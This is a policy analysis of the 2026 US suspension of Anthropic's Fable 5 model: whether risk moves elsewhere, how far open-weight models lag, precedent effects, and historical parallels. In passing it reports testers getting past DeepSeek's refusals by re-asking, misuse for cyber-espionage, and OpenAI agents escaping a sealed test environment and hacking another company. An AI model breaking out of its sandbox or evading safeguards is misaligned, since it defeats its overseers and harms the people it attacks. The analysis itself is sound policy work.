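A restriction directly prevents the harm that people would have caused with the model. The amount of risk that it displaces depends on how much of the dangerous use continues elsewhere and how dangerous that use is there.

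| Dangerous use that moves | Risk per use, compared with the restricted model | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Same | 80% |
| 60% | Half | 70% |
| 60% | Same | 40% |
| 60% | Double | −20% |

In the last row, the restriction makes people less safe. Figures for all users are a poor guide to the first column, because attackers have a strong reason to look for a substitute, while a hospital's IT department may do without one.

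### Where the activity goes

When a customer switches to a foreign developer's closed model, the developer can still monitor and withdraw it, but that developer answers to another government. American testers examined Fable 5 before its launch, but they would not have that access to a model on Chinese servers. If investors and researchers follow the customers, the ability to build models moves abroad too, which is much harder to reverse.

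An open-weight model is often weaker than the restricted one, but it can still be riskier to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, the institute's testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks.

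Some people keep using the restricted model unlawfully or in disguise, for example through a VPN, a front company or a reseller. The restriction then has no effect on them, and they may be the users it was meant to stop. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, but it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used one in late 2025 to automate most of a cyber-espionage operation against about thirty targets. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* discusses this case.

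Disguised users can also copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Anthropic told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far. The June suspension left little room for disguise because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. A limit that in practice applied only to foreigners would have let more disguised users through.

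Lastly, activity can move inside the restricted developer, whose staff can usually keep using a model while the public waits. Because computing power is scarce, the developer may use servers that would have served customers to train its next model instead, and dangers inside the company may grow. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions a recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed testing environment and hacked another company. Delaying a public release would not have prevented this.

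Outsiders can't directly measure the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months before the public could use a model of that class, so the gap was at least that long in the spring. If development continues while a release is delayed, the gap grows by the length of the delay. The June directive was unusual because it also barred Anthropic's foreign staff, who regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) compared keeping the directive in force to telling the company to stop developing models.

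### How far behind are open-weight models?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

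The gap depends partly on the day of measurement. It was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so an average is more informative. In an analysis published in May, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, which was the government's main concern in June. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025. The low end of AISI's estimate comes from 70 short hacking tasks, and the high end comes from simulated company networks, which an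 AI must attack in many steps without help. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

A lag of a few months is still a large difference in ability, since on METR's trend a model 93 days behind can handle tasks only about 55% as long. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

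Attackers can also narrow the gap with better software around a model. Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, stresses the importance of this software, called a harness, which gives the model tools and controls how the model is used. A Prague company used a harness to reproduce Anthropic's few verifiable hacking results with a much smaller and cheaper model.

### How a narrow gap shortens the benefit

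If a government withdraws one developer's model, attackers lose that level of ability only until someone else offers it. Raschka's scores allow a rough estimate of how long that would have taken for Fable 5. Fable 5 must have scored below 337, because Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, reached it on November 4. So even if Commerce had never lifted the controls, people who rely on open-weight models would have gone without that general level of ability for at most 145 days.

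The true figure could be higher for hacking, where open-weight models lag further behind. A long ban might also have slowed open-weight developers if they learn by distilling American models. But OpenAI and other closed developers could have matched Fable 5 well before November.

A narrow gap also limits the value of better safeguards. An attacker blocked by Fable 5's new classifier can turn to an open-weight model that is a few months older and has no classifier. The classifier still prevents attacks that need the newest abilities, but only for the few months until open-weight models gain those abilities.

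Defenders also need the gap between closed and open-weight models. AISI describes it as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If an open-weight model catches up 6.5 months after a closed model's release, whatever the government does, a 19-day suspension that covers defenders takes away about a tenth of that time.

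### Allied governments' words and money

The suspension alarmed American allies. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that the British member of Parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that its foreign owners could unplug it. The European Commission was more restrained and was still assessing what the controls meant for users in the EU, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). By contrast, AI Frontiers quotes Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, who said that Europe was "better off without these models" because of their security risks.

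The largest public spending plans came before the suspension, so they can't be credited to it. The Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days before the directive. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission had not confirmed who would pay. Canada announced its own AI sovereignty plan a day later, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026).

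RUSI reports that around the time of the suspension, a group of British companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. A project like this takes more than a few days in June to organise, so the suspension probably didn't start it. So far the suspension's clearest effect is on what people say, but it may also have helped supporters of such plans win money and votes. An evaluator could look for this in later budgets.

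National projects don't always bring activity under friendlier control. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. A country that wants a model nobody can switch off may end up with a Chinese one. Froman noted that this works against the US aim of getting allies to build on American technology.

### Did users move to Chinese models?

Use of Chinese models has grown sharply, but most of the evidence suggests that the growth began before the suspension. Much of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*, the combined share of OpenRouter tokens going to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% by June. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*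 (2026) reported that Chinese models handled about 60% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

The timing suggests that the suspension was not the main cause of the shift toward Chinese models, although the headline of the first of these articles attributes it to the restrictions, as does a news-agency report, eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. If the suspension had been the main cause, the shift should have started in June and slowed in July. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter in February, and the trend continued after Fable 5 returned. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), DeepSeek took first place in weekly requests on August 3, ending Google's 51-week run. Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*, attributes the shift to price rather than ability.

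Token shares also exaggerate how much business has moved, because people use cheap models more freely. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token, 60% of the tokens would account for only 13% of the spending. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch models. Ramp's records cover a wider range of businesses, and Fortune (2026) reported that among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

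Some customers did react to the suspension itself. The Information spoke to developers and executives who felt let down after building on Fable 5 and then losing it. The crypto exchange Coinbase was trying GLM-5.2 and a Kimi model in the same weeks, though its chief executive presented this as a way to keep costs flat. The suspension plausibly sped up, by a small amount, a shift that price was already driving. Testing this would require weekly data on individual customers, to compare those who had used Fable 5 with similar ones who hadn't.

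### Restricting the substitutes

In July, officials in Washington considered limiting Chinese and open-weight models in turn. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened to sanction foreign developers that distil American models, after claims that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Masnick doubted those claims because Fable 5 had been on sale for such a short time.

Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies behind it. The letter argues that open weights increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. OpenAI and Google joined a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign, although it says it opposes a ban. Masnick objects that the conditions Anthropic favours would remove most of what makes the models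 useful. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

A ban would affect lawful users much more than attackers. American banks and software companies would stop using Kimi, some would go back to American models, and defenders would lose a tool they use. A criminal who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. A ban could reduce risk over several years if it deprived Chinese developers of money they need to train better models, but they give their weights away and have customers in many other countries.

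### American satellites, 1999 to 2014

Older restrictions show how displacement can develop over a decade or more. In the 1990s, American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets, and two of those companies helped Chinese engineers investigate launch failures. Congress feared that this advice would improve China's missiles, so from March 1999 it required a State Department licence to export commercial communications satellites, as for weapons. The rule also covered parts, so a European satellite with one American component needed American permission.

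American manufacturers then lost market share. In its 2012 report *Competing for Space*, the Aerospace Industries Association put the American share of satellite exports at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. It estimated that the industry lost $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009, along with about 9,000 jobs a year. In a 2006 article in *The Space Review*, the analyst Ryan Zelnio found that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing had averaged 83% before the change and 50% after it.

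How much the rules contributed to this decline is disputed. The association represents manufacturers that wanted looser rules, and its comparison starts four years before the rules changed. European manufacturers had been merging and improving anyway. The collapse of telecommunications shares after 2000 also cut demand for satellites. In a year with only 20 large orders, each order represents five percentage points of market share. None of these figures comes with an estimate of what would have happened without the rules.

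There is better evidence that the rules gave foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. The French company now called Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of components covered by the rules, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. China also learned to build such satellites itself and launched one for Nigeria in 2007 and another for Venezuela in 2008.

Avoiding American parts was harder than expected. Thales Alenia dropped its line of satellites designed to avoid them in 2013, after it emerged that an American supplier had sold it controlled electronics without the required licence. In November 2014, the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. Demand for large satellites fell soon afterwards, so it is unclear whether American manufacturers would otherwise have regained their lost market share.

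The rules may also have protected missile technology, a benefit that the market-share figures don't measure. For AI, the case suggests that finding substitutes takes years, and that companies make the effort when they expect a restriction to last. Three weeks without Fable 5 gave them little time to do so, but fear of another suspension could also lead them to seek substitutes if it persists.

### The limits on stem-cell funding

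In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study new lines with private or state money. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) by tracing how often later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, built on early stem-cell discoveries. They compared this with another young field, RNA interference, which the policy did not affect.

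American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40% below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then the gap narrowed. The recovery came mainly from researchers at elite universities, who could more easily find other funding, and from Americans working with foreign partners, who could do restricted work through laboratories abroad.

If foreign laboratories did more stem-cell research because Americans were doing less, this comparison exaggerates the loss. The partial recovery is still informative because it began before President Obama lifted the limits in 2009. An evaluator who stopped early would have overestimated the lasting effect, as with market concentration after the EU's privacy law.

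The two cases differ in who had to move. An airline or broadcaster could switch from an American satellite to a European one by signing a different contract. A biologist would have had to leave a university, a team and often a country, so many found new funding or foreign collaborators instead. By analogy, the use of AI models should move elsewhere much faster than their development.

### What can't easily move

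Few countries have enough computing power, talent and capital for frontier AI development. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power. AI Frontiers points out that even Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026 and agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at a competitor's data centre. Money alone isn't enough. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, yet its models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe's €422 billion plan comes to only about $49 billion a year, shared among five kinds of technology.

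A developer that faces a restriction in the United States therefore can't easily rebuild in Paris or Toronto, and European rivals can't quickly take its place. This is a strong argument against the fear that a short restriction would push frontier development to allied countries, but the argument is weaker for China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, finds that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite severe limits on computing power, partly because they share their work. Users have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

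The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies responded to American limits on chip exports by concentrating on open models that were "good enough". If so, an earlier restriction helped to create the substitutes that now weaken restrictions on closed models. A country with scarce computing power may be unable to build the best models but can still build ones that are only a few months behind, which are adequate for many displaced users.

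Skilled people are scarce too, but a badly designed restriction can lead them to work elsewhere. If the June directive had kept foreign researchers away from Anthropic's best models for a year, some would probably have left for other employers, perhaps abroad.

Other countries may also adopt similar rules, leaving fewer places for restricted activity to go. Suppose 60% of dangerous use would move elsewhere and be just as risky there, so that a restriction achieves a net reduction of 40%. If the countries that would receive half of the displaced use adopt an equally effective rule, and the people who would have gone there stop, the net reduction rises to 70%.

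At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition to set binding rules for frontier AI, according to the German Marshall Fund. The Fund argues that export controls on models can't work without allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, and that existing export-control groups are too slow because they decide by consensus. AI Frontiers proposes a more modest start, with middle-sized powers agreeing on how to test models and track incidents.

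An agreement among allies would help most with rival closed models and customers who use false identities. It would help much less with open-weight models unless China joined, since seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese-built and open-weight. Even if China joined, new rules could only affect future releases.

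## Does one restriction lead to others?

A suspension that lasts three weeks can still affect how a government treats the models that come afterwards. The precedent effect puts a value on this influence:

precedent effect = (chance of a later restriction after this one − chance without this one) × value of the later restriction

Suppose a suspension raises the chance that the government will restrict another model within five years from 30% to 50%. If the later restriction would prevent $15 billion of harm and cost $5 billion, its net benefit is $10 billion, and the precedent effect is a gain of $2 billion (20% × $10 billion). If it would prevent no harm and cost $10 billion, the precedent effect is a loss of $2 billion.

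Critics of the June 2026 suspension often assume that the precedent it set is harmful. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that they could lose their flagship products with little notice. But someone who expects that a future model will have to be stopped within hours might welcome that precedent.

Officials will probably get some later restrictions right and others wrong. If 60% of the extra restrictions are worth $10 billion each and 40% do $20 billion of net damage each, the average extra restriction loses $2 billion. The precedent effect is then a loss of $0.4 billion, even though officials are right more often than not.

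A restriction can also change the form of later ones that would have happened anyway. If the chance of a later restriction stays at 30%, but officials learn enough from the first to raise the value of the next from $2 billion to $6 billion, the gain is 30% × $4 billion, or $1.2 billion. To include such changes, an evaluator has to multiply chance by value with and without the first restriction, then subtract.

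### How one decision makes another more likely

Lawyers call this the slippery slope. In a 1985 article with that title, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that people who make the argument accept today's decision as harmless in itself and warn about a different decision later. They also accept that a line could be drawn between the two, but predict that it won't be. Logic alone can't support that prediction. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes Schauer's complaint that many of these claims are "widely exaggerated" and that anyone who makes one should supply evidence. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, add that one step only has to make the next more likely, not inevitable.

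Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, explains how one measure can lead to another even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20% of voters oppose police cameras on street lamps, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, 30% think the equipment costs too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets only 42% of the vote, but cameras alone get 56% because most of the middle group also votes for them. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost no longer matters, and 60% vote to add face recognition, which is the result the middle group most wanted to avoid and helped bring about by voting for cameras.

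A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create something like those cameras for AI. It would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or fully shut down a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Once developers have built these controls, they will be easy for the government to use, so it may restrict models more often. It might also restrict them more gently, because the bill provides for responses that match the severity of an incident. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could reliably cut off foreigners only by cutting off everyone.

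Volokh advises people to ask what information, tools, experience and legal power each step gives the government. The June settlement gave the government information, because Anthropic promised it earlier access to future models. If a government tester finds a flaw in a model that its developer submitted voluntarily, that flaw could also be grounds for an export control.

No court has upheld or rejected the legal theory behind the controls, so Commerce can use it again. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the legal technology company Legion sued, and American judges usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to undo. They can make an exception for short-lived actions that the government is likely to repeat, but the challenger has to persuade them that it applies.

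Restrictions can also change attitudes. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that people tend to infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are sound. Many observers of the June directive instead concluded that the government had acted badly. Yet some of the directive's sharpest critics still wanted the government to have such a power. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and suggests that Congress may need to let presidents restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

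New agencies and routines can outlast the emergency that created them. The economist Robert Higgs called this the ratchet effect in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. According to the Mises Institute's summary of the book, government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier size. Mercatus Center's *The Research Program of Robert Higgs* lists the Great Depression, the two world wars and the Cold War as the main cases.

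The June events resemble a ratchet, because the export controls disappeared within three weeks while Anthropic's promises about access, reporting and joint research remained. But some of this growth in oversight might have happened anyway. Suppose a government reviews ten models a year before a crisis, 30 during it and 15 afterwards. If it would have been reviewing 14 by then without the crisis, the crisis added only one of the five extra reviews a year.

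### What did the June directive cause?

A common cause can make one restriction look like the result of another. Suppose models become so capable that the government has a 65% chance of restricting one next year if it has never done so before, and a 70% chance if it has. A second restriction will usually follow the first, but the first will have raised the chance of the second by only five percentage points.

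Much of what happened after June 12 had started earlier. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them on May 5. By then, the department's testers had completed more than 40 assessments.

| Later development | Sign that the directive contributed | Reason to expect it anyway |
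|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved companies | OpenAI had planned an open launch, and changed the plan two weeks after the directive | The June 2 order already provided for early release to trusted partners |
| The White House completes a secret review framework | Developers had a new reason to take part | The order had set the deadline and put the NSA in charge of deciding which models it covers |
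| Developers give officials earlier access to models | Anthropic promised this as part of the settlement | Five developers already had testing agreements |
| Congress considers powers to stop a model | Critics of the directive asked for a lawful procedure | Sponsors mostly cite the models' abilities and later accidents |

The GPT-5.6 preview is the best evidence of a precedent effect. The Center for American Progress quotes Altman's announcement that the limited preview had replaced a planned open launch at the government's request. Within days of the June 2 order, OpenAI had said it would give the government early access to covered models, so it would probably have submitted GPT-5.6 for testing even if Fable 5 had stayed online. It would have been less likely to let officials approve its first customers. The directive therefore seems to have influenced how much developers conceded more than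 whether the government reviewed their models.

The government's secrecy also began before the directive. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report, from about a week after the order, that officials had told Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on October 13.

### The bills in Congress

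Eight days before the directive, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her support. Mythos also prompted the executive order, so the draft and the order share a cause.

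The two representatives replaced the draft in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. Rep. Obernolte's office said the bill covers developers that invest heavily in AI research, requires them to accept independent assessments, and exempts smaller companies.

Other bills responded to later events, not to the directive itself. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked another company. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and developers could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who wanted tools for pacing automated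 AI development. The bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors.

The SAFE AI Act also has a different stated cause. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare this bill with a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

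- SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.
- MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- FRONTIER would also rely on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

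Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If Congress passed it, practices that began with a letter and a phone call would become law, which would be strong evidence of a precedent effect. The bill may not pass soon. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

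Congress could also respond to the June directive by making restrictions harder to impose. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Fable 5 would not have met this test if Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings is accurate. Officials who feared a worse jailbreak might have argued otherwise, but they would have had to show that the danger was imminent.

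Anthropic says that the draft contains proposals it has been promoting since June. Those proposals predate the directive, so the draft is not simply a reaction to the suspension. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on June 10 that Amodei wanted mandatory testing. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework also called for a legal power to block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. Two days after the Axios report, Commerce stopped Anthropic's own models by other means.

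Limits like those in the draft could make it easier to pass a good restriction. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a measure they like because they fear what it will lead to. If the law firmly rules out the later step, they can safely support the first. The June order offered developers this kind of reassurance by disclaiming mandatory licensing, until Commerce used its export powers.

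### A voluntary process that is hard to refuse

In June, giving officials advance notice of a model became closer to asking their permission. Before then, a developer could launch a model after telling officials about it, as Anthropic says it did with Fable 5. By the end of the month, OpenAI was showing officials its plans and its model's capabilities in advance and giving them the names of its first customers.

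The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) discusses what happens if the 30-day review ends while officials and a developer still disagree. Because the process is voluntary, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, but it would have to consider possible legal and financial backlash, a threat the June directive made much more credible. The administration's dispute with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts had already given other developers a reason to cooperate, so the directive doesn't fully explain their compliance.

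Tillipman describes how the government could also exert pressure through its purchasing, without making any threat. The large developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. An agency choosing between two AI products could give extra points to the one whose developer had taken part in the review. Later it could refuse to consider any product without a review. It could also require its contractors to impose the same condition on their suppliers, which would extend the review to developers with no government contract.

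Other federal programmes have become more binding in this way. FedRAMP, for example, began as White House guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. It became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Something similar could happen to the AI framework without another emergency. The June directive would then be only a small part of the reason for the eventual rule, although it may have made the rule arrive sooner.

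The main difference is that FedRAMP had a public baseline, while the AI framework relies on a classified test. The NSA's director can also decide that a model is covered even if its developer never asked. Tillipman accepts that officials should keep test questions and attack methods secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But a company that loses sales because of a classified standard has little chance of challenging it.

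### Is early involvement worth a poor procedure?

Some critics of the process still think the government was right to get involved. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by an AI policy consultant, starts from the premise that security review before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Brennan Center wants officials to keep enough leverage to slow or halt releases while defences catch up. These critics think the lasting damage would come from secrecy and improvisation, which Congress or a later administration could correct.

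Restricting a model early has some value as practice. If a government has never stopped a model, its first attempt might come during a real attack, when officials don't know whom to call, which power to use or how many hospitals depend on the product. Officials learned some of this in June, when, by Anthropic's account, the danger was small. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model will need to be stopped urgently in the next few years, and that this experience would prevent $10 billion of damage by speeding up the response. The practice would then have an expected value of $500 million.

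But officials can also learn bad habits. They learned from the June episode that they can stop a model without publishing evidence or consulting other departments, and that the developer will then make concessions. If the next developer expects the same treatment, it may tell officials as little as possible about any flaw it finds. Early government involvement depends on developers sharing bad news, so punishing them for it could undermine the main benefit.

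De Mooy's proposals would keep the review but limit officials' discretion. Officials would publish a list of the kinds of capability that trigger a review. If they missed a fixed deadline for a decision, the developer could release the model. Any further restriction would need a named legal power, written reasons and a way to appeal. An advantage of these proposals is that they don't require the two sides to agree on how dangerous Fable 5 was, which they still dispute.

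### How nuclear rules accumulated

American nuclear power is the usual example of safety rules that kept growing. During the 1970s, regulators issued many new requirements, often for plants already half built. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, estimated that between the early and late 1970s regulation increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. Builders had to redo finished work, and each month of delay added interest on loans. Utilities were already cancelling orders when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to another round of requirements.

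Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in costs these rules caused. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They found that costs rose much more slowly in most other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues objected that these figures leave out interest during construction, which is one of the main costs of delay.

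*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the rising cost of building American nuclear plants. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. However, the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of poor management, because inspections and paperwork also require more supervision.

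It is also unclear how much one nuclear rule led to another. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff argued in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that regulators tightened standards because the number of reactors was growing. If each of ten reactors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, there is about a 1% chance of an accident somewhere that year. With 100 reactors the chance is nearly 10%, so regulators must make each one about ten times safer to keep the total risk at 1%. If he was right, growth was a common cause of the successive rules. AI use is growing much faster than nuclear power ever did, so the rules for each model will probably get stricter even if no restriction sets a precedent.

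The accumulated nuclear safety rules probably prevented some accidents, but they also helped keep coal plants running, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. An early safety rule can therefore do harm by setting a precedent, even if each later rule makes what it regulates safer.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had the opposite experience. In 1974, soon after they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to voluntarily stop some experiments. The group feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and cause disease. After a conference at Asilomar, California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that banned certain experiments and required secure laboratories for others.

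For a while, restrictions on recombinant DNA research seemed to be leading to more. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate it, but none passed. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s scientists could do most of these experiments with few special precautions.

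NIH changed its guidelines mainly because of new evidence. In one set of experiments, its scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Researchers had also done thousands of experiments under the guidelines without a known case of illness from the altered organisms. NIH could act quickly because it had issued the guidelines itself, for research it paid for, and could change them without a vote in Congress.

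Review routines for recombinant DNA research lasted longer than the strict rules. Universities still have biosafety committees that review this research, although most of the experiments that alarmed people in 1974 are now ordinary. This continued review is a mild and probably useful ratchet.

### Encryption exports

Encryption is a closer parallel to the June directive because the government used export controls on software. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market products only if they used weak encryption, typically with a 40-bit key. The rules did not limit encryption inside the United States, but some companies found it simpler to sell one weak version everywhere, much as Anthropic later switched off its models for everyone.

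The government also used its export rules to influence how companies designed their products. From the end of 1996, it let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop systems through which officials could recover the keys. Similarly, Commerce lifted its controls in June 2026 after Anthropic promised to cooperate on future models.

The controls then became harder to defend. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A year later, Lance Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Software companies were losing sales, and online shops needed secure payments. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls on source code violated free speech, although it later withdrew the ruling so that it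 could rehear the case. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export encryption of almost any strength after a one-time review.

The old rules were still harming security 15 years later because many servers continued to support the weak export versions. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force a secure connection to use them.

Even at their strictest, the encryption rules had one advantage over the 2026 framework. De Mooy points out that the government published the key lengths that triggered a review while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company could tell which products needed a licence, and critics could break a key of that length to show that the threshold made no sense.

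### The EU's postponed duties

The EU also relaxed part of its AI Act before that part took effect. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The EU then moved most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Industry had lobbied for more time and had a good practical argument, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

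The postponement leaves the law in place, so it is too early to call it a reversal. The EU also kept the duties for general-purpose models on their original schedule. Legislators found it easier to delay rules that companies had not yet started following than to cancel rules an agency was already enforcing.

### What made reversal possible

NIH and the Commerce Department could loosen their rules without a new law, whereas the EU needed its Parliament and member states to agree. By this measure, the American AI restrictions should be easy to reverse. Lutnick ended the June controls with a letter, and a president could abandon the framework in a day. But officials could reimpose the controls just as quickly, so a reversal gives developers little lasting security.

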